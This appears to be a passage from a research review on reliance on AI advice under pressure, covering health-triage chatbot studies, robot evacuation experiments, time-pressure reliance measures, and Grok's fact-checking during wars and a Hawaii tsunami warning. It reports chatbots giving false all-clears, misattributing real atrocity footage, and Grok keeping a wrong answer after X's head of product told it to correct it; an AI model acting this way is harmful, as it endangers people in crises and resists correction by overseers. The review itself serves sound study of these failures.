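In their checks with Ramaswamy and colleagues' original prompts, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 32 trials, even though it had to choose a letter. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in only 7 of 16 asthma trials and 9 of 16 ketoacidosis trials. The two models had shown the opposite pattern in the asthma experiment. When the researchers gradually removed the exam rules from the original prompts, some models improved and others got worse.

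The study has other limits, most of which Fraile Navarro and colleagues acknowledge. They couldn't access ChatGPT Health in Australia, so they tested general models instead. Language models wrote the scenarios under a doctor's direction, and two of the tested models also graded the free-text answers. Those two models agreed 94.7% of the time, but grading by human clinicians would have been more convincing.

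ChatGPT Health's explanations also suggest that the letters weren't the only problem. In several of the asthma responses, it wrote that the patient needed prompt medical attention but was not in obvious respiratory failure, or that the attack "doesn't appear immediately life-threatening". A patient reading this might well wait until the next day, whatever letter came after it. However, the system wrote these explanations under the same exam rules, and it might have written something else without those rules.

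Ramaswamy and colleagues' data don't clearly support their argument that their error rates are probably a lower limit because real patients give less complete information than the vignettes did. Without objective data, ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice in 46.9% of emergency responses, compared with 56.2% when it had the data, though the difference could easily be due to chance. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' asthma tests, the shortest patient messages also led to the right recommendation in every trial. A model may give more cautious advice when it has less information. This helps in emergencies but also produces false alarms. Without objective data, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care in 95.3% of responses about problems that patients could safely have monitored at home.

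Fraile Navarro and colleagues make a good case that 52% is not a stable estimate of how ChatGPT Health performs in use. But their results don't show that real users would do better, and Bean and colleagues' trial gives reason to doubt it. Participants in that trial could write freely and ask as many questions as they liked, yet they still got worse answers than the models produced when given the full scenario.

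#### Suicide alerts

ChatGPT Health can display a banner directing people to a US crisis line. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it on seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts. They wrote each scenario with and without objective data, making 14 vignettes, and tested each vignette in 16 variants. The banner appeared in 41 of the 224 responses and never appeared for 10 of the 14 vignettes.

In one scenario, the patient had a specific method in mind. The banner appeared in all 16 responses without lab results and in none of the 16 with normal ones, though normal lab results are no reason to withhold a crisis line. In another scenario, where the patient had no specific method in mind, the banner appeared in 23 of 32 responses.

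The alerts look erratic, so users and their families can't know when to expect one. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from the researchers' institution, describes them as inverted relative to clinical risk, but that is too strong a conclusion from seven scenarios. Alerts appeared in 17% of responses about active suicidal thoughts with a method and in 24% of responses about active suicidal thoughts without one, and each figure comes from a single scenario. In the one scenario with only passive thoughts of death, they appeared in 6% of responses, which is the opposite of an inverted pattern. Ramaswamy and colleagues wrote in their reply to reviewers that they found no systematic relationship between the alerts and severity.

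The written advice may still have been sound when the banner was missing. In the main test's clear-cut psychiatric cases, only 1 response in 64 recommended care that was not urgent enough. Other products also respond incompletely to crises. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, the crisis response was complete in 12 of 30 cases for ChatGPT, 8 for Gemini and 4 for Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

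### What assigned scenarios cannot show

In all these experiments, the researchers decided what people or models would be asked. Bean and colleagues assigned scenarios at random and required everyone in the AI groups to consult the model at least once. These rules make the comparison between groups fair, but they remove people's choice of whether to consult the model. They also give a cold about the same weight as a brain bleed, so a trial with real people can still produce an item-weighted score.

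A peer reviewer of the ChatGPT Health study raised this problem, arguing that people in an emergency are more likely to call an ambulance than consult a chatbot. Ramaswamy and colleagues replied that some people will use the product in emergencies because it is free, available at all hours and open to urgent questions, and that even rare failures can add up to real harm. Both points can be true, because if few people ask about emergencies, these failures have little effect on the average result per use, but the total harm may still be large. Mount Sinai cites OpenAI's figure that about 40 million people a day seek health information from the tool.

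People who choose to ask a chatbot may also differ from people whom researchers assign to use one. Yun and Bickmore (2025), in *Online Health Information–Seeking in the Era of Large Language Models*, surveyed 297 people online, of whom 21% had used chatbots for health information and 98% had used search engines. Chatbot users tended to be younger and more favorable toward AI in medicine. About 48% of them followed the advice and 19% checked it against another source, and both rates were lower than for search engines or health websites. The survey didn't measure whether the advice was right, so it can't show whether following chatbot advice less often prevented more harm than checking it less often caused. Chatbot use has also grown a great deal since the survey.

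Participants reading about someone else's symptoms aren't frightened or in pain either. Bean and colleagues note that their study left out the urgency and stress of a real illness, which could change what people ask and how readily they accept an answer.

Studies of patients' own use can record their decisions to consult a chatbot. *More than Decision Support* (2026) asked patients to submit their conversations with language models, explain why they had turned to one that day, and describe what their doctors told them. Without a comparison group, such a study can't show what those patients would have done if they hadn't used a language model. A trial could study patients' own use with a comparison group by giving a random half of its participants access to a chatbot for several months and comparing the health decisions of everyone in both groups, including people who never asked it anything.

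## Experiments on reliance under time pressure and in emergencies

Researchers have tried to recreate the urgency and stress missing from Bean and colleagues' trial in experiments with artificial smoke, countdown clocks and money.

### A robot in a smoky hallway

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016) reports the best-known of these experiments. Each participant followed a robot marked "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room to fill in a survey and read an article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which took 13 participants there efficiently and another 13 by a roundabout route. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, the robot was pointing to an exit at the back of the building, and all 26 followed it instead of leaving by the marked exit they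 had come in through.

Only the 13 participants who had seen the robot navigate badly provide evidence on whether people overlook a robot's past mistakes. With a sample this small, even a result of 13 out of 13 is compatible with a true rate as low as about 79%.

The researchers then gave 16 more participants stronger reasons to distrust the robot. According to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016), some of them saw the robot stop moving and heard from an experimenter that it had broken down. For six others, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, and most of them still didn't leave the way they had come in. R&D World reports that of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, 2 waited with it and 3 left by the marked exit. Since the first 26 all followed it, so did 11 of the other 16. Participants questioned the robot's directions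 only when it made obvious errors during the emergency.

Following the robot in the main experiment wasn't necessarily a mistake, because it pointed to an exit. People in a fire tend to crowd toward the door they came in by, which can be deadly, and a robot that sent some of them another way could save lives. The dark room was the only test of whether people would follow harmful advice, and only six people faced that choice.

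It is also unclear whether participants trusted the robot or the people running the experiment. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers suggested that participants may have known they weren't in danger, followed the robot out of politeness, or thought they had to follow it to complete the study. The last explanation is quite plausible, because the researchers had told participants that the experiment was testing the robot's ability to guide people. Wagner, one of the researchers, reports in his slides for *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that participants gave the emergency low scores for realism and that few noticed the exit sign. Wagner, Robinette and Howard (2018) caution in *Modeling the Human-Robot Trust Phenomenon* that a decision may look like trust when the person saw no alternative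 or felt social pressure.

A later experiment by Booth and colleagues, which Wagner also describes, avoided some of these problems because the students didn't know they were taking part. Shortly after they had received a security warning, a robot asked them to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse for coming in, 80% opened the door. In interviews, 15 students said they had considered that it might be carrying a bomb, and 13 of them let it in anyway. People may therefore comply with a robot even when no experimenter is reassuring them. But this wasn't an emergency, so the experiment doesn't show that urgency makes people more compliant.

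The smoke experiment doesn't show that either, because every participant heard the alarm. The closest comparison is Robinette, Howard and Wagner's *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (2017), in which people had to find their way out of a virtual maze against the clock, twice, and chose each time whether to use a robot guide. When the robot performed poorly, participants' reported trust fell by 53%, and those who reported less trust were much less likely to choose the robot again.

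Georgia Tech Research Institute suggests that the robot in the smoke-filled hallway became an authority figure under the pressure of a realistic emergency. That may be right, but the two experiments also differed in other ways. People had to ask for the robot in the maze, whereas in the hallway it was already there and pointing. People had too little time in both experiments, so time pressure alone doesn't make them forgive a robot's mistakes.

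People also follow robots less when they have something else to follow. In *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020) simulated an evacuation in which a robot pointed one way and a crowd went another. When the robot gave no explanation, about 78% of participants went with the crowd.

### Measuring how people use advice

Someone can only follow the robot or not, but a person who estimates a number can move part of the way toward an AI's answer. Researchers measure how far she moves by the weight of advice:

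weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first estimates 20%, the AI suggests 40% and she settles on 30%, the weight she gives the advice is 0.5. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice, 1 if she adopts it fully, and negative if she moves away from it. It is undefined if her first estimate equals the advice.

For yes-or-no questions, two measures are common:

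relative AI reliance = wrong first judgments corrected after good advice / all wrong first judgments followed by good advice

relative self-reliance = right first judgments kept despite bad advice / all right first judgments followed by bad advice

If someone starts out wrong on 20 questions where the AI is right and corrects 12 of them, her relative AI reliance is 60%. If she starts out right on 10 questions where the AI is wrong and keeps her answer on 7, her relative self-reliance is 70%.

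The two measures have to be read together because a person who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second, and a person who never follows it scores the reverse. If pressure raises one measure and lowers the other, people may just be following the AI more or less often. If it lowers both, they have become worse at telling good advice from bad.

### Pathologists with ten seconds per image

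Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work in pathology, most of them with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again, this time with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images had a ten-second time limit. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

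| Average error, in percentage points | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| Ten seconds per image | 15.3 | 12.2 |

The AI reduced the average error by 3.1 points under time pressure and by 1.8 points without it, but the difference between the two reductions could easily be due to chance.

Participants' average weight on the AI's advice rose from 0.48 without a time limit to 0.54 with one. The rise was statistically significant (p = 0.017), but the reported figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.01 to 0.11. Neither weight is obviously too high, since Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that a weight of about 0.5 is generally rational for independent, well-meant advice and that people typically give it only about 0.3.

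Part of the rise may not be reliance at all. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a modified formula:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The measure counts any change from the first estimate as reliance, including a change away from the advice. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI, but her second estimate of the same image differs from her first because two weeks have passed. If her first estimate was 20%, the AI suggests 40%, and her second estimate is equally likely to be 15% or 25%, the measured weight averages about 0.21. If her second estimate is equally likely to be 10% or 30%, the average is about 0.38. Rushed estimates are probably less consistent, so time pressure could raise the measured weight even if the AI had no more influence than before.

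Rosbach and colleagues also ran a regression that predicted people's final estimates from their own first estimates and the AI's. With time pressure, the coefficient for the AI's estimates rose from 0.41 to 0.48, and the coefficient for people's own estimates fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This agrees with the other result, but inconsistent first estimates could distort it too. Inconsistent first estimates would predict the final estimates less well, and the AI's estimates would seem to matter more because they also track the true answer.

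Time pressure didn't increase the number of times people dropped a right answer for a wrong one. An estimate counted as right if it was on the correct side of 25%, the share of tumor cells needed for a common DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted judgments (about 7%), a person who had been right alone ended up wrong along with the AI, and half of these cases occurred under time pressure. The average error was larger in that half (27.8 points, compared with 19.4), but with only 19 cases in each group and a wide spread, the difference could well be chance.

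In another 29 judgments, people who were wrong on their own switched to the right answer, which the AI had also given. The AI reduced the average error, but when people crossed the 25% line toward its answer, the change was wrong more often than right. Some of those people might have changed their minds without the AI, but no group repeated the task unaided, so the number is unknown.

Participants with more experience gave the AI's advice less weight, by 0.06 for each step up a four-category scale. The most experienced group would therefore give it about 0.18 less weight than the least experienced, three times the difference that time pressure made, although only two participants had under five years of experience. The more experienced participants did not necessarily use the advice better, since someone who discounts all advice also discounts good advice.

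### Raising the stakes

Emergencies often combine time pressure with high stakes, but the two may affect people differently. People may think longer when they have more to lose, but they can't if they face a countdown.

Johnson (2025), in *Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust?*, invented a disease of cartoon animals made of blocks, so that anyone could learn to diagnose it from an X-ray. The 52 participants diagnosed 40 animals alone and then the same 40 with recommendations from an AI, which was right about 28 of them. The high-stakes group read that the disease was life-threatening and its treatment invasive, and could earn a bonus of up to £4.50. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild, and could earn a bonus of up to £1.50.

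The high-stakes group took longer over their decisions but followed wrong recommendations significantly more often, with a modest effect size (r = 0.27). They also did worse on relative self-reliance, which counts only the cases a person had got right alone, but this result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.054). The two results are close enough that the difference in significance matters little.

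High-stakes participants caught fewer of the AI's mistakes, even though the bonus rules gave them more reason to catch them. They needed at least 75% accuracy to earn anything, so copying an AI that was right 70% of the time would have earned them nothing. Low-stakes participants could earn part of their bonus by copying it.

In *Raising the Stakes*, Haduong and Smith (2024) at first reported nearly the opposite. They asked 85 online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, first alone and then with an AI's verdict. Forty received fixed pay. The other 45 could lose a bonus, at $0.80 per mistake on high-stakes reviews and $0.10 on low-stakes ones. On high-stakes reviews, the bonus group corrected more of their mistakes after good advice than the fixed-pay group did, and held on to right answers about as often. On low-stakes reviews, they gave up more right answers.

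Haduong and Smith concluded that people use AI advice more appropriately when the stakes are high. But the effects were tiny (correlations of about 0.02), and people's accuracy was 48% with fixed pay and 49% with the bonus at risk. The researchers had chosen reviews so that the AI was wrong on half of them, so both the people and the AI did no better than chance. This resembles Guo and colleagues' extreme case, in which no level of reliance is better than another. People could have done better only by recognizing which advice was good, and their accuracy provides no evidence that they did.

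A later version of the study, with 302 participants, did not support the original conclusion. Putting a bonus at risk made people spend 40% longer on their first judgment and 10% longer considering the advice, but it brought no consistent benefit, and Haduong and Smith rejected their hypothesis. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, people with a bonus at risk corrected more of their mistakes than people without one. Explanations written by a language model helped only people who were under no pressure.

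A 30-second limit did more harm, lowering relative AI reliance, relative self-reliance and accuracy. Haduong and Smith attribute this to anxious participants relying on the AI, and one participant did describe simply following it when timed. But if people had only followed the AI more often, they should have corrected more of their mistakes, which would have raised relative AI reliance. Since both reliance measures fell, a better explanation is that people became worse at choosing which advice to follow.

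### Whether the advice comes first

Some of the disagreement about time pressure may come from whether people see the AI's answer before or after they form their own. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two experiments in which people with less time stayed closer to whichever answer came first. Rastogi and colleagues showed people the AI's prediction at the start, and those with less time were less likely to move far enough away from it when it was wrong. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's recommendation only after people had made a decision, and those with less time were less likely to switch to it.

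The same time limit can therefore cause overreliance in one design and underreliance in another. The pathology results fit this pattern, because the AI's estimate was on the screen while participants made their second estimate. The hotel review results fit it less well. Participants judged each review before seeing the AI's answer, so hurrying should have made them keep more of their correct answers, but they kept fewer.

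Swaroop and colleagues found that people under time pressure responded faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's recommendation before deciding. Showing the advice first works well if the AI is usually right, but Rastogi and colleagues' result suggests that it leaves people more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes.

Timing also affects whether a system can regain trust after a mistake. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015), in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, ran simulated evacuations with 319 people. An apology from the robot restored trust only if it came when the robot was asking people to follow it again, not straight after the mistake. This is a little worrying, since an apology gives people no information about whether the robot's next directions will be right.

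People with relevant training can benefit from AI advice even when they have little time. Mastrianni and colleagues gave 35 medical providers a limited time to decide whether injured children in 12 simulated cases needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The providers made more correct decisions when a simulated AI summarized the patient's information and recommended what to do than when they had no AI, although some of its recommendations were wrong. A summary alone didn't significantly improve their decisions, but it wasn't significantly worse than a summary with a recommendation. Every decision had a time limit, so the experiment can't show whether hurrying made the providers rely on the AI more.

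### From countdowns to real crises

The measured changes in reliance are so small that they would hardly affect the reliance-weighted outcome. The invented assistant described earlier is right about 96% of routine questions and 70% of emergencies, and emergencies make up a fifth of its use and have ten times the stakes. If people's reliance were 0.48 for both kinds of question, its weighted accuracy would be 77.4%. Raising reliance in emergencies to 0.54, as in the pathology experiment, would lower that only to 76.8%. This estimate is rough because the weight of advice isn't quite the same as the chance of following an answer. Still, an effect of this size matters far less than how often people turn to the assistant in emergencies.

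Greater reliance can also be the right response to pressure. The pathology participants tended to do worse alone when they had only ten seconds, so they had more to gain from help. If a time limit harms a person's judgment but doesn't change the AI's accuracy, that person should give the AI more weight. The hotel-review experiment is more concerning because its time limit led people to make worse choices about the advice and reduced their accuracy.

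The direction of the effect isn't settled even for time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite one earlier study in which people relied more on automation when time was short and another in which they relied on it less. The tasks range from estimating cell counts to spotting fake reviews, and the participants range from pathologists to online workers with no particular skill at the task. With 28 participants in one experiment and 52 in another, researchers can't separate the effects of expertise, task and design, and they could easily miss a moderate effect or overestimate a small one.

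None of these participants faced a serious loss either. Johnson's participants could lose a few pounds, and the pathologists' estimates affected no patient. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real laboratory comes from a backlog of cases rather than a timer on each one.

Real stress may also change behavior in ways that a timer doesn't. *From 911 to Hospital* (Hou, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by LeBlanc and colleagues in which paramedics handled a simulated cardiac emergency. Under high stress, they still carried out well-rehearsed checklist steps, but their communication, memory of the case and overall performance got worse. According to Hou and colleagues, stress can sharpen attention when people feel able to cope, and tends to impair memory and organization when they don't. A paramedic who has drilled for an emergency and a member of the public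 facing one for the first time might therefore respond to the same AI advice in opposite ways.

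## Chatbot use in wars, disasters and personal crises

People in a real crisis, unlike participants in the evacuation and countdown experiments, decide for themselves whether to ask an AI for advice. The largest public record of this comes from the social media platform X, where users can tag xAI's chatbot Grok under a post and ask whether the post is true. These exchanges are public, so outside researchers can count and check them. Companies share much less about private chats. NPR's *As Iran and Israel fought, people turned to AI for facts* (2025) reports that neither social media companies nor chatbot makers had released figures on how often people ask chatbots about current events.

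### Fact-checking on X

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) counted 1,671,841 English-language fact-check requests that users sent to Grok and to the X account of Perplexity, an AI search company, between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two bots. On a sample of 100 posts, Grok agreed with human fact-checkers 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other 64.0% of the time.

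Grok compares better with fact-checkers in the September 2026 revision of *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026), which counts 1,555,275 requests and uses 188 rated posts. Grok agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of those posts, while the fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. That gap of 1.4 points is down from 9.5 in the earlier version. Both percentages measure agreement rather than accuracy. Because the fact-checkers agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, a bot that was always right would still disagree with many of their verdicts.

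In the earlier version, Renault and colleagues also tested Grok through its API, which software developers use. The API versions agreed with fact-checkers more often than the bot on X did, and about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with each other. A test of the API could therefore overstate how well Grok serves people on X, even if it used exactly the questions they ask.

In an experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. But *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026) found that wrong or inconclusive AI fact-checks also changed people's trust in news.

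Estimates of how often people use Grok to check facts vary. *Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues) sampled 41,735 interactions from August to November 2025 and classified 21.7% as fact-checking and 51% as general information-seeking. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) sampled 169,137 exchanges from March to May 2025 and found that 17.8% were attempts to verify something. The studies cover different months and languages and define fact-checking differently, so these figures and the 7.6% don't show a trend.

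Most of Grok's answers reach hardly anyone but the person who asked, so an error usually misleads one person unless somebody repeats it. Half of the answers that Mei and colleagues followed had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that started the conversations had a median of 39,304 views. In Bobek and colleagues' sample, 76.8% of users appeared only once. Some of them probably asked Grok other questions that the sample missed, but anyone who asks only once has no chance to learn where it is unreliable.

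The main alternative to Grok on X is Community Notes, where users write corrections to posts and rate each other's corrections. Wack and Warren studied 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026 and found a median response time of 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the posts that people asked about ever displayed a Community Note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question. People could look outside X, but those who stayed on it usually had no alternative to Grok.

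Of the posts that Grok labeled true or false, it labeled 51.4% true. If those labels were correct, a user who disbelieved every post she doubted would have been wrong about half the time. A useful fact-checker has to confirm true posts as well as expose false ones, and some of Grok's worst wartime mistakes were labeling real footage as fake.

### Chatbots and emerging news

Current chatbots can answer questions about the day's news well when a reliable report exists. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots over 14 days in February 2026 on 2,100 multiple-choice questions based on same-day BBC reports in six languages. The chatbots could search the web.

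| Test condition | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% |
| All six systems, questions in Hindi | 79% |
| Web search switched off | 51–61% |
| Questions containing a false premise | 19–70% |

When the researchers removed the five answer options from one day's questions, accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 17 points. This matters because people on X ask Grok questions without giving it answer options.

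The systems' dependence on search is a bigger concern in a crisis. More than 70% of their errors came from finding the wrong source or no relevant source, and they almost always answered correctly once they found the right article. But every question was based on an article the BBC had already published. In the first hour after an attack, there may be no such article, and this test can't show what the systems would do then.

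The results for false premises are also worrying, because people often ask chatbots questions that assume a rumor is true. For example, someone might ask when the authorities canceled an evacuation, even though they hadn't. The most vulnerable model accepted false premises 64% of the time.

Other tests give mixed results. NewsGuard (2025), a company that tracks misinformation, reported that 11 AI systems failed 40% of the time on false claims that had spread in June 2025. It blamed fast-moving events in which false claims spread before accurate reporting was available. A year later, NPR and NewsGuard tested chatbots and search engines on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and repeated them uncritically less often than search engines did, though the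 AI summaries above search results did worse.

### The June 2025 Israel–Iran war

The Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a policy group, studied Grok at the start of this war. Its report, *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war*, covers about 450,000 posts that Grok published in English, Arabic and Spanish between June 12 and 15. A language model classified nearly 130,000 of them, or 29%, as related to the conflict, and nearly half of those concerned misinformation and verification.

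In Bobek and colleagues' sample from that spring, only 9.5% of exchanges were about war. The comparison is rough because DFRLab counted indirect references, such as mentions of regional tensions, and the two samples cover different languages. Still, the share of Grok use that was about war very likely rose when this war began.

DFRLab's most useful evidence comes from Grok's replies about an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which received over 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times, and it replied 312 times. Before a Community Note appeared, 31% of its replies wrongly confirmed that the video showed damage at Tel Aviv's airport. Another 3% accepted the damage as real but placed it at a different airport. Grok sometimes gave opposite answers within the same minute, but a user who read only the reply to her own question would not have seen the contradiction.

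Grok started citing the Community Note within about a minute of the note appearing, and used it in 67 replies to call the video inauthentic. Some replies still treated the video as real, but overall accuracy improved, so the people who asked earliest got the worst answers.

Finding reliable news didn't always help Grok answer correctly. When users asked about another fake video, of collapsing buildings in Tel Aviv, Grok said it was real and cited accurate reports from CNN, CBS News and *Newsweek* that weren't about that video. Grok did better with a rumor that an Iranian general was an Israeli agent and was safe in Israel. In more than 170 replies, it consistently said that it could not verify the claim.

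Other chatbots also had trouble with images. When NPR asked about one picture, ChatGPT and Gemini correctly answered that it wasn't from this war, but then attributed it to other military operations. Claude responded that it couldn't authenticate the material. That answer would get no credit on most accuracy tests, but it may be the safest one for a user who is about to share the picture.

The 31% figure is Grok's error rate on one fake video that many people asked about. It is not Grok's error rate for the war, because DFRLab chose these cases for their prominence and difficulty. The video would be one item in an ordinary benchmark but 312 in a record of use.

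### A false all-clear during a tsunami warning

On July 29, 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Russia's Pacific coast triggered tsunami warnings around the Pacific. According to The Star's *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information*, the authorities issued a warning for Hawaii at 2:43 p.m. Grok then told a user that they had canceled it at 3:23 p.m. and added that "Hawaii is safe." The warning stayed in force until after 10:30 p.m., and the waves didn't arrive until the evening. Four minutes after the false claim, Grok correctly told another user that evacuations were under way and that the warning was still active.

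Scoring one answer wrong and the other right gives an accuracy of 50%, but how much each answer helped or harmed the user depended on where she was and what she did next. The false all-clear hardly mattered to someone in an office on high ground. It could have been fatal to someone on the beach, though she would have had several hours to see a correction. The danger would have been greater if the waves had been minutes away.

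The tsunami caused no major damage, and there is no record of anyone staying near the shore because of Grok. The good outcome doesn't make Grok's answer any less dangerous. The case also doesn't show that people in Hawaii were worse off for having Grok, since other users may have learned about the evacuation from it, and everyone could check the official warning, which was clearly the better source.

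Social media users also reported false safety information in Google's AI overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. One critic got an overview by adding "+ai" to the search, so that example doesn't show what people saw by default. Google said its search results update quickly as new information appears, and it later added a dedicated alert to tsunami searches. A fixed official alert seems better than a more accurate summary because it doesn't depend on a language model finding the latest bulletin.

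### The war that began in February 2026

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026, and a ceasefire took effect on April 8. RTÉ's *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking* reports that mentions of Grok on X rose about 42% on the first day, from a daily average of 1.27 million to 1.8 million. A few days later, Elon Musk, who owns X, encouraged people to use Grok to check any post.

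Several of the errors RTÉ describes concern real events. A genuine video showed fires along a street in Tehran after Israeli strikes. Grok identified it as footage of a 2017 wildfire in California and kept doing so after users challenged it. Grok did not correct its answer even when X's head of product told it to do so in light of a Community Note. It also said that a video of a fire in Glasgow showed Tel Aviv, first dating the fire to the current war and then to 2024.

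The most serious case involved a missile strike on a girls' school in the Iranian city of Minab, which killed at least 160 people. Factnameh's *Grok Amplifies Misinformation as Users Turn to it for Iran War Content* reports that Grok attributed footage of the aftermath to a 2014 attack in Peshawar, Pakistan. RTÉ describes another reply in which Grok attributed footage to a 2021 attack in Kabul. Some users were claiming at the time that the strike had never happened, and Grok's answers lent support to that false claim.

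Answers could also depend on the language of the question. Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service, describes two wrong answers Grok gave about an AI-generated video of missiles falling like rain. Grok called it real footage of Iranian strikes on Israel when asked in English, but when asked in Arabic it said the video had nothing to do with Iran and linked it to Gaza.

Grok also gave many correct answers, including about Minab. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) counted 3 Grok replies that mentioned Factnameh on the day before the war, 147 on the first day and 214 on the second. By the ceasefire, Grok had mentioned Factnameh 560 times in 17 languages. In some of these replies, Grok used Factnameh's findings to confirm that the school footage was genuine or to identify AI-generated videos.

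Neither counting citations of a fact-checker nor collecting errors gives an error rate, because neither method uses a representative sample of the questions people asked. The first favors good answers and the second favors bad ones. In *Who gets Grokked the most?* (2026), Mantzarlis, who studies online deception, strongly advises against trusting Grok's verdict on a single fast-moving story or war image, but accepts that Grok may be right more often than wrong over a large number of posts.

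These collections rarely show what people did with an answer. One exception is from August 2025, during the war in Gaza, when Grok claimed that a news agency's photograph of a starving girl there showed a child in Yemen in 2018. RTÉ reports that people publicly accused a French lawmaker of spreading disinformation because he had shared the authentic photograph. The lawmaker hadn't asked Grok anything, so an average of its users' results would not include the harm to him.

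### Does use rise while accuracy falls?

The evidence that use rises is reasonably good. Mentions of Grok rose by 42% on the first day of the 2026 war, and war seems to have made up about three times its usual share of Grok's posts in June 2025. Some of the 2026 increase may have come from X being busier overall, since X reported record use in the days after the attack. Grok's use can also jump for other reasons. Mei and colleagues found fairly steady daily volumes in autumn 2025, except for a sharp rise that began on the day Grok's account posted a marketing video.

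It is much harder to tell whether accuracy falls in a crisis, because none of these studies scored Grok the same way on calm days and crisis days. Renault and colleagues' data cover the June 2025 war, but they include only 188 rated posts over eight months, less than one a day, which is far too few to compare calm and crisis days.

The closest substitute is to ask the same question before and after good evidence appears. From February 2026, reporters at Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put neutral questions to ChatGPT, Grok and three Gemini models just before publishing a fact-check, then asked again afterward (Full Fact, 2026). In five months they found 39 major errors, 33 before publication and 6 after, including one new mistake among the 6. If the reporters repeated every question, major errors fell by about four-fifths after publication. Full Fact doesn't give the total number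 of questions, so the error rate is unknown, and other news reports may have contributed to the improvement.

OpenAI criticised Full Fact for using the API instead of the ordinary ChatGPT product, and for giving the models links to posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date. It retested the same claims on its website and found that the website consistently debunked them. But the fact-checks were online by then, so the retest doesn't show how the website would have answered before they were published. Using the API may even have favoured Grok, because its API versions did much better in Renault and colleagues' comparison.

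The evidence suggests that chatbots are least accurate in the first hours of an event, before anyone has checked the claims, which is also when many people ask about them. In Wack and Warren's data, among questioned posts that received a Community Note, the first note was written a median of half an hour after the first question to Grok.

A hypothetical calculation illustrates how much this could matter. Suppose Grok is right about 69% of war questions, as it was about whether the fake video showed Tel Aviv's airport, and 90% of everything else. If war questions rise from 9.5% to 29% of its use, its average accuracy falls from 88% to 84%. If each war question has ten times the stakes of any other question, its accuracy weighted by stakes falls from 79% to 73%. The surge in use accounts for about 6 of the 17 points between 90% and 73%, and the rest comes from the higher stakes and lower accuracy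 on war questions.

In wartime, the gap in accuracy is probably negative, but the gap in benefit could be positive or negative. Before anyone has published a check, a user's other sources may be just as poor as Grok. Once a good report is available, Grok is more accurate, but a quick search is too.

Grok may also be weakening Community Notes, one of the alternatives to it. Indicator, a publication about online deception, describes a study in which Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou projected Community Notes activity without Grok. In the three months after Grok's launch on X, the numbers of note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all below the projection. A projection can't rule out other causes, but if Grok did cause the shortfall, it is drawing people away from a source its answers depend on, since they improved because of the note on the airport video.

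### How many people discuss suicide or show signs of psychosis

People mostly discuss personal crises with chatbots in private, so the main figures come from the companies that run the chatbots. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these percentages represent roughly 1.2 million and 560,000 people. The two groups may overlap.

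OpenAI warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so small changes in definition could change the numbers considerably. The figures also don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed or helped. Many users would have had suicidal thoughts even if they had never used it, and some may have turned to it because they were already having them.

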